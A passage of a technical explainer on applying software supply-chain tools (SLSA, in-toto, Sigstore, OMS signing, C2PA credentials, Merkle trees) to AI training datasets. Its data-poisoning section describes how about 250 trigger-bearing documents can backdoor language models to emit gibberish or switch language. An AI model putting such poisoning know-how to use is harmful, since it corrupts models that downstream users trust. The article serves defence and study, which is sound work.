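# Applying software supply-chain security frameworks to training datasets

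## What do software supply-chain frameworks do, and why apply them to training data?

A software supply chain is everyone and everything involved in making a program and delivering it to users: the developers who write its source code, the outside libraries they use, the server that compiles it all into a package, and the site where people download it. Supply-chain security frameworks are rules, file formats and services for recording who did what at each stage, so that a user can check the record before running the program. Since about 2021, researchers and companies have tried to extend these frameworks to the datasets used to train AI models. A dataset also has a supply chain, made up of collectors, cleaning programs and download sites, and a language model (a model trained to predict text) learns its behaviour from the resulting data.

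The best-known attack on a software supply chain came to light in 2020. Intruders broke into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and planted a program that added malicious code to each build. SolarWinds then shipped the result to its customers, including US government agencies, as an ordinary update. Reviewers reading the company's source code would have found nothing wrong. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Okafor, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2024), uses the case to illustrate a four-stage pattern in which the attacker compromises a weak point, alters something there, waits for the alteration to spread to users downstream, and then exploits it.

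### Data poisoning

Training data can be attacked in much the same way. Data poisoning means placing or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Often the aim is a backdoor: the model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input, so ordinary testing tends to miss it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it,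 but 100 were not.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in the experiment, that would have been 260 million tokens. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. Gibberish is a mild harm, and the largest model, at 13 billion parameters, is small compared with the leading models of 2026. In a related experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Even so, the finding changes what a defender has to worry about, because one person can write a few hundred documents. Someone poisoning web data also does not always need the first of the four stages, since putting up a web page requires no break-in.

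### Digests, signatures, logs and attestations

The frameworks use a few cryptographic tools. The most basic is the digest, a short fixed-length value that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from a file. A SHA-256 digest is 64 characters long whatever the file's size, and any change to the file changes the digest. For example, the digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. A digest identifies one exact piece of content, but it doesn't show who made it, so an attacker who can replace a dataset on a website can also replace the digest printed beside it.

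A digital signature ties a digest to the holder of a key. Only the signer's secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Software signing tools sign the short digest instead of the file, and *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating datasets and models, adopts this method. If a university signs its corpus and a mirror site then alters one record, the downloader's signature check fails.

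But keys are hard to manage. Owners lose them, thieves copy them, and downloaders have to find out who owns each one. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids much of this trouble by tying signatures to login identities. The signer's computer generates a new key pair and presents proof of a login, such as an email account. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the proof and issues a short-lived certificate linking that identity to the public key. The computer signs once and then deletes the private key.

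Sigstore also records the digest, signature and certificate in a transparency log, an append-only public record designed so that anyone can detect later changes or deletions. If a thief uses a researcher's login to sign a fake corpus, the log doesn't prevent the misuse, but the researcher can discover it by checking the log for unexpected entries.

A bare signature also doesn't state what it means, so signer and checker must agree beforehand whether it means "I made this file" or "this file passed our tests". An attestation makes the meaning explicit. SLSA's *Software attestations* defines it as an authenticated statement about one or more artifacts, where an artifact is any fixed piece of data. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the statement contains a subject (the artifacts, with their digests), a predicate (the information about them) and a label for the type of predicate.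 The statement is wrapped in a signed envelope. In plain words, a statement might read, "Build service B produced the file with digest 9c4f… by running version 2.3 of the filter on the file with digest 71aa…." The signature shows that B made the statement, but the checker still has to trust B that it is true.

In-toto provides the common format for such statements and a framework for checking them at each step of a supply chain. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a statement of provenance should contain. Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from, what went into it and how it was made, and SLSA's levels grade how far a user can trust that record. Sigstore supplies signatures and the log. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of an artifact's components. SLSA's maintainers compare the bill of materials to the ingredient label on a food packet,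 and SLSA to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. They also note that SLSA does not assess code quality and offers little protection against a malicious producer.

### From source code to corpus

To apply these tools to data, one can treat raw data as the source code, the pipeline that cleans it as the build, and the finished corpus as the package. The fit is fairly close because engineers already define a build broadly. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), defines it as any process that turns input artifacts and parameters into output artifacts. A program that reads a million web pages and writes out the half-million in English meets that definition. When somebody trains a model on the finished corpus, training is also a build, and the corpus is one of its dependencies, as a borrowed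 library is for a program.

In an example pipeline, a corpus for a language model passes through five steps, from web pages to files that a training run can read.

| Step | Output | Where the tools would attach |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl: a program requests web addresses and stores the replies | Archive files, a snapshot of the pages | A manifest (a list of the files with their digests), the crawl operator's signature, and an attestation with addresses and times |
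| Text extraction: a program strips out menus, scripts and markup | Plain-text documents | An in-toto attestation linking the archives' digests to the text files' digests, with the extractor's version |
| Filtering: rules or a classifier drop pages by language, quality or source | A smaller set of documents | The same kind of attestation, plus the thresholds and the classifier's digest |
| Deduplication: a program removes copies and near-copies | A set with few repeats | An attestation with a great many inputs, since the program compares documents across the whole corpus |
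| Tokenised shards: a program converts text into the numbers a model reads and packs them into files | The finished corpus | An attestation that includes the tokeniser's vocabulary file, a signature over the manifest of shards, and a bill of materials for the release |

SLSA applies mainly to the last four rows, which involve a builder (the system that runs the process and attests to the provenance). Sigstore can sign and log every statement in the right-hand column. The digests link these statements because the output digest from one step reappears as an input digest in the next, so a checker can trace a shard back to the archive it came from.

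Suppose an employee with access to the storage swaps one filtered file before deduplication runs. The deduplication step will record an input digest that the filtering step never produced, and anyone who compares the two attestations will find the mismatch. Attestations would not keep out 250 poisoned pages that an outsider had put on ordinary websites before the crawl. If those pages pass the filter, every digest matches and every signature verifies. The attestations do accurately record how the pages reached the shards, so an investigator can later trace which corpora took them in.

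The data pipeline is more like a software build than training is, in that some of its stages are reproducible. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, observe that two runs of the same training procedure give different weights, so an outsider who repeats the run and gets a different digest learns nothing from the mismatch. They class preprocessing as deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output, so an outsider can check it by comparing digests. The crawl can't be checked by repeating it, because websites can change without notice and a second crawl a week later will not return the same pages. Everything downstream therefore depends on how completely the first crawl recorded what it found.

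### Early proposals

The idea of protecting training data by tracking its origin predates the present tools. Baracaldo and colleagues used provenance to look for poisoned data in 2017, though without cryptographic hashes. Stokes, England and Kane (2021) of Microsoft Research presented the first full design along supply-chain lines in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They complained that people copied training data widely but seldom authenticated it with anything better than an MD5 hash on a website. MD5 is an old hash function, and attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. Stokes and colleagues were also wary of relying on programs that detect poisoned examples, because these work statistically and so both miss attacks and raise false alarms.

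The VAMP system extended AMP, which Microsoft had developed to authenticate news images and video. Project Origin, an alliance of Microsoft, the BBC, CBC and the *New York Times*, had already adopted AMP. A VAMP manifest contains a list of digests, a name for the object, its copyright notice and a pointer to the master copy. The dataset's creator signs the manifest with a conventional certificate and either embeds it in the dataset or stores it separately. The creator can also enter it in a public ledger to establish the order in which objects appeared. A signer's own clock is poor evidence of that order, since the signer can set it. Before training, the model's developer checks the signatures and recomputes the digests of the data, the labels and the training software. After training, the developer issues a manifest for the model.

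VAMP computes one digest for a small file, but splits a large file into chunks and computes a digest for each, so that several machines can check them in parallel. It can also align the chunks with minibatches, the small groups of examples that a model trains on at one time, so that a training job can check each minibatch as it arrives, but the creator must then compute a separate set of digests for every minibatch size that a developer might choose.

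The part of VAMP closest to the five-step pipeline is the transformation manifest, which points to the manifests of the objects the new object was made from. Stokes and colleagues give the examples of a fine-tuned model that points to its pretrained model and an uncompressed dataset that points to its compressed original. A user can follow these pointers to trace a model to its datasets. But the key fields of a manifest describe the object and name its parents, and none is set aside for the command or settings that produced the object, which is a considerable gap for a corpus whose character depends on the filter's thresholds.

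VAMP's threat model also favours the defender, because it assumes that the computers, operating systems and software tools in the VAMP infrastructure are all secure. Stokes and colleagues claim protection against only one class of data poisoning, in which somebody tampers with a dataset after its publisher has signed it. In the same month, *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021) proposed a bill of materials for AI that would list a model's data sources and labelled datasets, and the human expertise used to curate them.

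Mihai Maruseac, Sarah Meiklejohn and Mark Lodato made the connection to software tools explicit in an October blog post (Google, 2023). They proposed that developers sign finished models with Sigstore, so that users could tell if a hosting site had swapped the file, and that training systems produce SLSA provenance, as software build systems do. The provenance file would include details specific to machine learning, so a user might spot a model trained on bad data, and a developer who found a flaw in a training library could identify which models to retrain. They pointed out that existing build services such as GitHub Actions could already run jobs that need no specialised chips and issue provenance for them.

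The post says that SLSA needs no special extensions for machine learning, because training is a build like any other, but it also concedes that SLSA needs more work on describing datasets and pretrained models as dependencies. Both can be true, because the format can record any input that has a digest. The concession matters more for data, since a dependency on "the web as of last March" has no digest until somebody stores a copy. ReversingLabs, a security company, collected reactions from practitioners, several of whom made a similar complaint. Steve Wilson of the security firm Exabeam warned that a signature can show that nobody has altered a dataset, but not that the dataset is good or safe, and that training data is often too large and changeable to sign in any useful way.

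Google's 2023 post treated data only as an ingredient of the model. The 2024 white paper applied the comparison a stage earlier, treating the transformation of a dataset as a build, as described above. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommended that each cleaned dataset become a separate artifact with its own provenance document, linked to the original. They acknowledged that Google's data provenance did not yet convey the integrity of the data, and that they had not decided whether to record a dataset by its address alone or to commit cryptographically to every record in it.

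Work on signing moved faster. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a finished tool for signing models. The same line of work led to the OMS signature format, which may also cover datasets. A month later, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explored how publishers could use Sigstore to sign a model and prove properties of the datasets behind it. By then, governments had taken up the general idea. *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), written with five other US and foreign agencies, advises organisations to hash their datasets, sign the originals and every revision, and keep provenance in a signed append-only ledger. It also warns them not to assume that web-scale data is clean.

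### Where the comparison strains

SLSA defines source integrity partly by whether a revision represents its producer's intent, and in a code repository each change normally carries an account name. A crawler gathers pages from a vast number of writers. Most are unidentified and few meant to contribute to a corpus, so it is unclear whose intent an attestation about those pages could represent.

Google's internal system for software, from which SLSA descends, requires several people to approve each code change. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that this may be infeasible for training data. The 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues poisoned was trained on 260 billion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading day and night would need almost 1,500 years to read them all. If nobody reviews the data, proof that the build processed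 it faithfully may be of limited value.

It is also harder to say what counts as malicious in training data than in software. Analysts can often identify malware by what it does when it runs, such as stealing a password or connecting to an unknown server. A poisoned document does nothing by itself. Besides the gibberish attack, Souly and colleagues taught models to switch from English to German after a trigger. A training example for that attack can be little more than a text that changes language partway through, and it is unclear what test could distinguish it from a legitimate bilingual page during filtering.

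## How is a dataset signed, and what does a valid signature show?

A signature covers bytes, whatever they mean, so nobody has to decide whether a document is malicious before signing or checking a corpus. This makes signing far easier to automate than review, but it also limits what a user can learn from a valid signature. A training team can use the publisher's key to check even the first copy of a signed corpus that it downloads. If the team instead records a plain digest of that copy, it can only compare later copies with the first. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) reports hearing engineers argue several times in a month that a digest does the same job as a signature. He replies that a recorded digest shows only that the bytes have not changed since somebody recorded it, and can't show that they were ever the right bytes.

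### Signing a folder of files

The most developed format for signing datasets is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to sign models, but one signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenisers and datasets together. A publisher can therefore sign a corpus in the same way as a model. Suppose a university has run the five-step pipeline and holds 100 terabytes of tokenised text in 100,000 files of one gigabyte each.

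1. The signing program reads every file and computes its digest, with SHA-256 or another supported hash function. It can also divide large files into pieces and hash each piece separately. Sigstore's *Releases*, the tool's change log, gives one gigabyte as the default size of a piece.
2. The program writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its digest. At 64 characters per digest, the university's manifest takes up about 6.4 megabytes plus the file names.
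3. The program places the manifest in an in-toto statement and signs that statement once.
4. The program saves the statement, the signature and the certificate or key information in a separate file, and leaves the dataset as it was. A publisher can therefore sign a corpus that is already on a download site without repackaging it.
5. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the two lists of digests.

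According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the tool that implements OMS, the tool checks the signature before it hashes the files. Without the signature check, comparing the hashes with the manifest would prove little, since an attacker who changed the files could also replace the manifest.

By default, the tool also treats an extra file in the folder as a mismatch. This is useful for datasets because many training scripts read everything in a folder, so an attacker could poison the corpus by adding a file without touching the signed ones. Version 1.1.0 introduced an option to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list. A team that turns it on should make sure its training script reads only the listed files.

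Version 1.1.1 of the tool, released in October 2025, has no features specific to datasets. It hashes files and pieces of files, but does not represent records, licences, crawl dates or splits between training and test data. In April 2025 Google described datasets as a future goal for the project, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write OMS, has also listed dataset integrity as a future feature. A 2025 talk at SciPy, a conference on scientific computing, proposed using the existing manifest to cover datasets and associated files. Publishers can already do this, so "support for datasets" might mean little more than documentation and advice.

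The project's contributors don't seem to agree on how much else the signature should carry. Maruseac and colleagues wanted to add metadata such as the sources of the training data. ralphbean, a contributor on the project's GitHub page, took the position in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the project would not add information that other attestations can express better. The argument is that people keep producing statements about an artifact after its release, such as security scan results. If the OMS signature covered a file that collects these statements, each addition would invalidate the signature.

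Under that plan, the university would sign the corpus with OMS and record its filter settings in a separate attestation. Someone could then delete the attestation without invalidating the signature. To guard against this, ralphbean would rely on users to refuse any artifact that arrives without the attestations they require.

### Keys, certificates and logins

OMS lets the publisher choose the signing method. The simplest is an ordinary key pair, and the publisher may keep the private key in a hardware device that prevents copying. A publisher can also use a certificate, a document in which an authority, such as a company's own security department, vouches that a key belongs to a named person or organisation. Users then need to trust only the authority's key instead of finding out who owns each key. The publisher must still protect a private key for years.

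The project recommends Sigstore's login-based signing as the default. To sign the university's corpus this way, a staff member logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login provider returns a token, a short signed message confirming control of an account such as corpus@university.edu. Sigstore's certificate authority checks this token before issuing the short-lived certificate. After signing the manifest, the program records the signature and certificate in the transparency log and receives a proof of the entry. The publisher uploads the certificate and this proof with the signed artifact, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

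An automated job can do the same. Its identity is then the address of a workflow file in a code repository, or the name of a cloud service account. For a data pipeline, this is arguably better than an employee's email address, because it ties the signature to a particular script rather than to a person who may leave.

The certificate lasts roughly ten minutes, according to *No, not RSA-2048*, a December 2026 article by the software security company Chainguard. Nearly everyone who downloads the corpus will check its signature after the certificate has expired. The user's program therefore needs evidence that the signature dates from those ten minutes, which it gets from the log or from a timestamp signed by an independent time-stamping service. Without that evidence, the program would have to either reject all expired certificates or risk accepting new signatures from a thief who had recovered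 an old key.

The public log also reduces privacy, because anyone can read the account names in it and see when each one signed. A company that prefers not to publicize its releases can run its own private Sigstore, which the OMS tool supports, but outsiders can then no longer check the log for suspicious entries.

### Committing to single records

A failed OMS check shows which file changed but not which document within it, and a one-gigabyte file may contain hundreds of thousands of documents. If a newspaper wants proof that a corpus contains a particular article, but the dataset's publisher is unwilling to hand over the rest of the file, the publisher can use a Merkle tree to prove that the article is included.

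For a dataset of four records, A, B, C and D, the publisher hashes each record to get four digests, called leaves. The publisher then hashes the leaves of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two resulting digests together to get the Merkle root, which the publisher signs. To prove that C is in the set, the publisher supplies the leaf of D and the joint digest of A and B. Without seeing A, B or D, the checker hashes C, hashes the result together with the leaf of D, hashes that together with the joint digest, and compares the outcome with the signed root.

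The root protects only the data included in the leaves. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) took about 9,600 traffic recordings labeled by vehicle type, changed the label on 48 truck recordings to "car", and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, the same as without the attack, because trucks were so rare in the data. The audio files had not changed, so a manifest of audio digests would still have matched.

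Dahme's remedy is to hash the label into the leaf along with everything else:

leaf = SHA-256(record identifier ‖ label ‖ digest of the audio file ‖ digest of the feature file)

The sign ‖ means that one item directly follows another. The feature file holds the processed sound, which the classifier reads. Changing any label changes a leaf, which changes every digest above it, up to the root. An implementation must fix the length of each field or put a separator between them. Otherwise record 12 with label 3 and record 1 with label 23 would both begin with "123". A text corpus usually has no labels, but its publisher could hash the web address, the time of the crawl and the digest of the text in the same way.

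The proofs stay short because each level of the tree halves the number of digests, so 30 levels can cover 2³⁰ records, or about 1.07 billion. Proving that one of those records is in the dataset takes about 30 digests of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, whereas a plain list of a billion digests would take up 32 gigabytes.

The short proof helps only someone checking a single record. To confirm that the whole corpus is intact, a trainer still has to hash all of it. In Dahme's design, the training program does this before loading any data and stops if the root is wrong. An ordinary Merkle tree also can't prove that a record is absent, and a newspaper that has forbidden the use of its articles would want that proof. To provide it, the publisher has to sort the leaves by identifier. It can then prove that a record is absent by showing that the records that would come just before and after it are adjacent.

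### The cost of hashing, and Sentry

Hashing takes most of the computing time in signing a large dataset. If one processor core hashes one gigabyte a second, 100 terabytes take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Files can be hashed separately, so 100 cores could finish in about 17 minutes, but many storage systems can't deliver the 100 gigabytes a second this would require.

Published timings include speeds both slower and faster than the one assumed here. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) put the time for SHA-256 on a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes. If "several" means four, 100 terabytes would take nearly three days. Early documentation for the OMS tool, copied on the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, lists a time of 2.1 seconds to sign a 14-gigabyte model. That is almost seven gigabytes a second,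 presumably achieved by hashing in parallel. Any of these speeds is acceptable for a publisher who signs a corpus once, but the wait is harder to accept for a team that wants to check the data every time it starts a training run.

There is also a gap between checking the data and using it. Ordinary tools hash files on the central processor (CPU), and the training program later copies the data to the graphics processors (GPUs). Spoczynski and Melara, who work on models at Intel, warn that somebody could alter an artifact between the check and its use. The same risk applies to a corpus that a team verifies once and then trains on for weeks.

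Two researchers at Purdue University built *Sentry*, which closes most of this gap by hashing the data on the GPU as it arrives for training. The main obstacle was that training programs read records in random order, often mixing several providers' data in one batch, whereas the digest of a file or a Merkle tree depends on the order of its contents. *Sentry* therefore uses a lattice hash, which adds the records' digests together, so the total is the same in any order. It treats each digest as a row of 32 numbers between 0 and 65,535 and adds the rows column by column, starting again from 0 whenever a column passes 65,535. With only two columns, the rows (3, 65,530) and (5, 10) would add up to (8, 4).

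Each data provider adds up the digests of its own records and signs the total. During training, the GPU adds each record's digest to a running total for that record's provider. After a full pass through the dataset, the program compares these totals with the signed ones. Because each total is a sum, a publisher who has to withdraw a record can subtract its digest and sign the new total without hashing the other records again.

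The developers tested this on CIFAR-10 (small images) and HellaSwag (short texts) with an Nvidia workstation GPU. The time-critical part of authentication ran up to 180 times faster on the GPU than on a CPU. The whole data pipeline, including loading and decoding, ran up to 27 times faster for images and 10 times faster for texts. In batches of 32, authentication's share of the pipeline's time fell from 41% on the CPU to 13% on the GPU for images, and from 76% to 5% for texts. Raising the number of data providers from 1 to 128 made authentication 15% slower. Storing a digest and a source label for each record made the image set 6.5% larger and the text set 5% larger.

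These are very small datasets. The 50,000 training images take up about 150 megabytes when decoded, less than 1/600,000 of the university's corpus. The check also finishes late, because the totals are complete only after the model has seen every record once. If the totals are wrong, the team has to discard that training. A wrong total also doesn't identify the altered record, so the team would need the stored digests of individual records to find it. VAMP, which checks each minibatch as it arrives, would catch the alteration sooner.

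The short digest may be a more serious weakness. An attacker can search for replacement records whose digests add up to the original total, and the search gets easier the more records the attacker can replace. The usual defence is to make the digests long. The Facebook software that the developers followed uses about two kilobytes for this type of hash, but they set theirs to 64 bytes.

Memory matters more than order when hashing models. A neural network's layers are scattered across the GPU's memory, and gathering them into one block before hashing takes time and doubles the space required. The fastest version hashes the layers in place and combines the results in a Merkle tree. It ran 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the CPU. The gains were smallest with SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have dedicated instructions. Another version records a digest for every layer, which is slower but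 lets a developer who has retrained part of a model show that the other layers are unchanged.

### C2PA's dataset credential

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed histories, called Content Credentials, to photographs and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to datasets and cites Stokes and colleagues on the poisoning attacks this should help prevent. A camera can embed a credential in a photograph, but the usual dataset formats can't hold one, so the publisher keeps it in a separate file, as with OMS. The credential contains the file's digest if the dataset is a single file, or a list of addresses and digests if it is a larger collection.

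The main difference from OMS is that a C2PA credential can list "ingredients", the earlier artifacts used to make the current one. Each ingredient has its own address and digest, and may have its own credential. An uncompressed dataset's credential can list the compressed file the dataset came from, and a model's credential can list its training set. OMS records that a set of files belongs together but leaves their history to other attestations. C2PA signers also need a certificate, whereas OMS signers can use a bare key or a Sigstore login.

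C2PA recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset, and explains that an attacker can poison a model by changing the split or the order in which the model sees the data. Separate credentials could also let an outsider test whether the evaluation data resembles the training data or whether the developer picked easy examples. A publisher could get the same protection against tampering by signing three folders with OMS, but the signature itself would not record the purpose of each folder.

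It isn't clear how well this would work for a language-model corpus. The published example has three parts with one video file in each, while the guidance mentions training sets with trillions of items. A list of a trillion SHA-256 digests would take up 32 terabytes, not counting the addresses. A publisher would have to list large files instead of individual documents, or nest one credential inside another.

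### What a successful check establishes

When a user successfully checks a corpus with OMS and a Sigstore identity, the files on the user's disk match, byte for byte, a manifest that somebody signed while able to log in as the named identity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a verified model as "exactly what was intended by its creators", which is more than the cryptography can support.

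A valid signature does not show who made the dataset, since a mirror site can sign a corpus that it copied from elsewhere. It also does not show what the signer intended, because an employee who signs the wrong folder by mistake still produces a valid signature. The log records the time of signing, so a corpus signed in 2026 may contain pages from 2019. If the files were poisoned before signing, the signature is still valid.

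A valid signature doesn't show that the corpus is current either. Suppose the university finds private medical records in its first release, withdraws it and signs a cleaned version. The signature on the first release remains valid, so if a mirror still offers the old files, through neglect or malice, users will detect the problem only if they know which version to expect.

### Weak points

To verify a signature, users need to know whose signature to expect. The OMS tool requires them to supply both the signer's identity and the login provider because, according to its documentation, verification has no sensible default. IBM, for example, tells users of its signed models to expect a particular ibm.com email address. Anyone with an email account can use Sigstore, so an attacker can sign a poisoned corpus as corpus@universlty.edu, with an "l" in place of the second "i", and publish instructions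 telling users to expect that address. The signature will pass verification for anyone who follows those instructions. Users therefore have to get the expected identity from somewhere other than the download page, and OMS does not provide it.

A stolen login token is a harder problem, because the thief can obtain a genuine certificate in the university's name and use it to sign a poisoned corpus. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a software release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a real one. Automated signing removes the need for an employee's password, but an attacker who takes control of the workflow can publish under its identity without stealing anything else. In a data pipeline, anyone with permission to edit the release script can in effect sign.

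The certificate's short life and the public log normally limit the damage. The log helps only if somebody checks it, and users who download the corpus before then get no warning. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for their own names and was still developing a tool for this when it released version 1.1.1.

In January 2026, GitHub (2026) published an advisory reporting that Cosign, Sigstore's command-line program, could accept a log entry belonging to a different artifact. Someone with a stolen identity or key could therefore have passed the check with an unrelated entry, and the victim might have searched the log without finding any record of the misuse. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the flaw.

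The other flaw, which Chainguard made public on December 3, 2026, removed the time limit. Sigstore supports a signature method called Ed25519, in which one degenerate public key has a single fixed signature that passes the check for every possible message. Sigstore should have refused to certify that key but did not. An attacker with one stolen token could obtain a certificate for the key and a timestamp for the fixed signature within the ten minutes. The timestamp records when the signature was made but is not tied to a particular file, so the attacker could attach the same certificate, signature and timestamp to a new file at any later date. The user's program would accept the file as signed by the victim in time.

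So a token that should have allowed only ten minutes of signing allowed it indefinitely. An attacker still had to steal a token, and couldn't use the flaw to impersonate anyone at will. The flaw affected Sigstore's software in Go, Rust and Python, and the OMS tool depends on the Python version. Chainguard found it with an AI-driven testing system and reported it on November 22, and the maintainers released fixes for all three languages the same day. Organisations that verify datasets have to install the updates themselves, because a fix on the publisher's side doesn't change the software they verify with. Chainguard says earlier tests missed the problem because neither the odd key nor the timestamp design was faulty by itself.

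In version 1.0 of the OMS tool, the command-line program could report that verification had passed when it had failed, and return the code that other programs read as success. An automated training job would then have gone ahead with altered data. Version 1.0.1 corrected this.

Signature methods may weaken over time. A dataset can remain in use for a decade, and Dahme warns that an attacker could collect signed manifests now and forge new ones once a quantum computer can break today's signatures. His design uses ML-DSA-65, a signature method from the US standards for resisting quantum computers. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is unclear whether any methods used to sign datasets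 are affected.

Sigstore is now better prepared for such a change. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes new settings that let the operator of a Sigstore service choose which signature methods it accepts. In future, an operator could accept only methods that resist quantum computers. If a signature method fails but the hash function is still secure, the university can re-sign its existing 6.4-megabyte manifest in moments. If SHA-256 failed, the university would have to rehash all 100 terabytes and would need other evidence that nobody had altered them in the meantime.

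## Can a data pipeline produce the build provenance that SLSA asks for?

SLSA provenance is meant to record how a corpus was produced, which an OMS signature leaves out. A data pipeline can meet most of SLSA's requirements for steps that run as programs on a managed server, as text extraction, filtering, deduplication and tokenisation usually do. But a provenance statement can qualify for the highest level while omitting some of the inputs that shaped the data.

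### The Build levels

SLSA 1.2 has two tracks. The Build track grades the process that turns inputs into an artifact, and the Source track grades how an organisation manages the source used in that process.

According to SLSA's *Build* overview, Level 0 means no provenance. Provenance at Level 1 may be unsigned and is "trivial to bypass or forge", so it mainly helps to catch mistakes. At Level 2, a hosted builder generates and signs the provenance, which protects against tampering after the build. At Level 3, the builder is also hardened, so tampering during the build would require an exploit beyond the ability of most attackers.

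SLSA divides the requirements between the producer, which here is the university releasing the corpus, and the builder.

| Requirement | Starts at | What would satisfy it for a corpus | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a suitable builder | Level 1 | A workflow service or cluster that can issue provenance | Ordinary job schedulers may record little about what a job read |
| Follow a consistent process | Level 1 | The same scripts and kinds of setting for every release | Teams tune thresholds between releases, so users can't easily tell a normal change from a suspicious one |
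| Distribute the provenance | Level 1 | Statement files beside the corpus on the download site | Users can't examine inputs that the publisher keeps private |
| Provenance exists | Level 1 | A file with the output's digest and a description of the run | No problem for automated steps |
| Provenance is authentic | Level 2 | The builder writes and signs the statement, and the filter script does not | The job may still supply its own list of dependencies at this level |
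| Hosted | Level 2 | Managed servers, shared or dedicated | Notebooks on a researcher's laptop, and labelling by hand |
| Provenance is unforgeable | Level 3 | A signing key that the filter's code can't reach, and a complete list of the settings that users chose | Small teams often administer the cluster they use |
| Isolated | Level 3 | A fresh environment for every run, with no influence from other jobs | Long-lived clusters, and caches that several jobs share |

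A typical research pipeline would probably start at Level 1, because the researcher submits a script to a shared cluster and the script writes its own log. Level 2 would require the cluster's control software, which the researcher can't alter, to write and sign the record. Even at Level 3, SLSA lets the job report the digests of its own output, which is convenient for a large corpus because the machines that write the files can hash them at the same time. A filter spread over 200 machines still counts as one build.

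SLSA's isolation rule does not stop a build from calling a remote service outside the builder's control, and this gap matters more for data than for most software. A short workflow on a hardened service could start a filtering job on an outside cluster, wait for it to finish and record the digest of the output. The provenance might qualify for Level 3 even though the hardened service had run only the few lines that launched the job. Data teams have a strong reason to work this way, because many programs compile on a single server but 100 terabytes of text need a cluster. A user should therefore check that the builder named in the provenance statement is the system that read the data.

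### The Source track

In a data pipeline, both the filter's code and the data it reads could count as source. SLSA's *Source* requirements fit the code well but fit the data only partly.

| Requirement | For the filter's code | For the data |
|---|---|---|
| Version control with fixed revisions (Level 1) | A Git repository | A stored snapshot, identified by the digest of its manifest |
| Unbroken history and a record of who made each change (Level 2) | Git history, with attestations from the hosting service | The record can name the employee or program that added an archive, but not the authors of the pages |
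| Readable comparison of two revisions | A line-by-line comparison | Useful for a small labelled set, but far too long to read for two monthly crawls |
| Continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules (Level 3) | Tests that every change must pass | Automatic checks, for example that each archive has a crawl date |
| Agreement of two trusted people to every change (Level 4) | Ordinary code review | Feasible for labels, hardly for crawled pages |

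The hosting system must also give each repository a stable address, authenticate the people who change it and issue a signed summary of the level each revision meets. A dataset hub could do all this without reading the data.

On a literal reading, an exception in Level 4 could let a web corpus reach that level without anyone having looked at a page. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from review, such as a program that imports code from another repository, provided that no one can change the robot's code alone. A crawler could meet that condition, although anyone with a website can influence what it collects. SLSA's advice on checking provenance also assumes that an attacker can start builds and publish packages but can't write to the source repository, which isn't true when the source is crawled pages.

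SLSA also allows an organisation to remove content from a repository's history for legal or privacy reasons. The organisation has to document the procedure, and should require an administrator and another trusted person to approve each removal. If the university deletes a medical record from its March snapshot, the snapshot's digest changes, and so does the digest of any later snapshot whose identifier depends on it. The attestations for the old filtered files then refer to a snapshot that the university no longer holds, so nobody can use them to repeat the filtering.

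### A provenance statement for the filtering step

Suppose build service B runs release 2.3 of the university's filter on the text extracted from a March 2026 crawl. The filter keeps English documents that a quality classifier scores at 0.6 or higher. SLSA defines the fields of the statement, which with invented values might look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Manifest of filtered files, SHA-256 9c4f… | Identifies the output |
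| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 | Tells the checking program how to read the rest |
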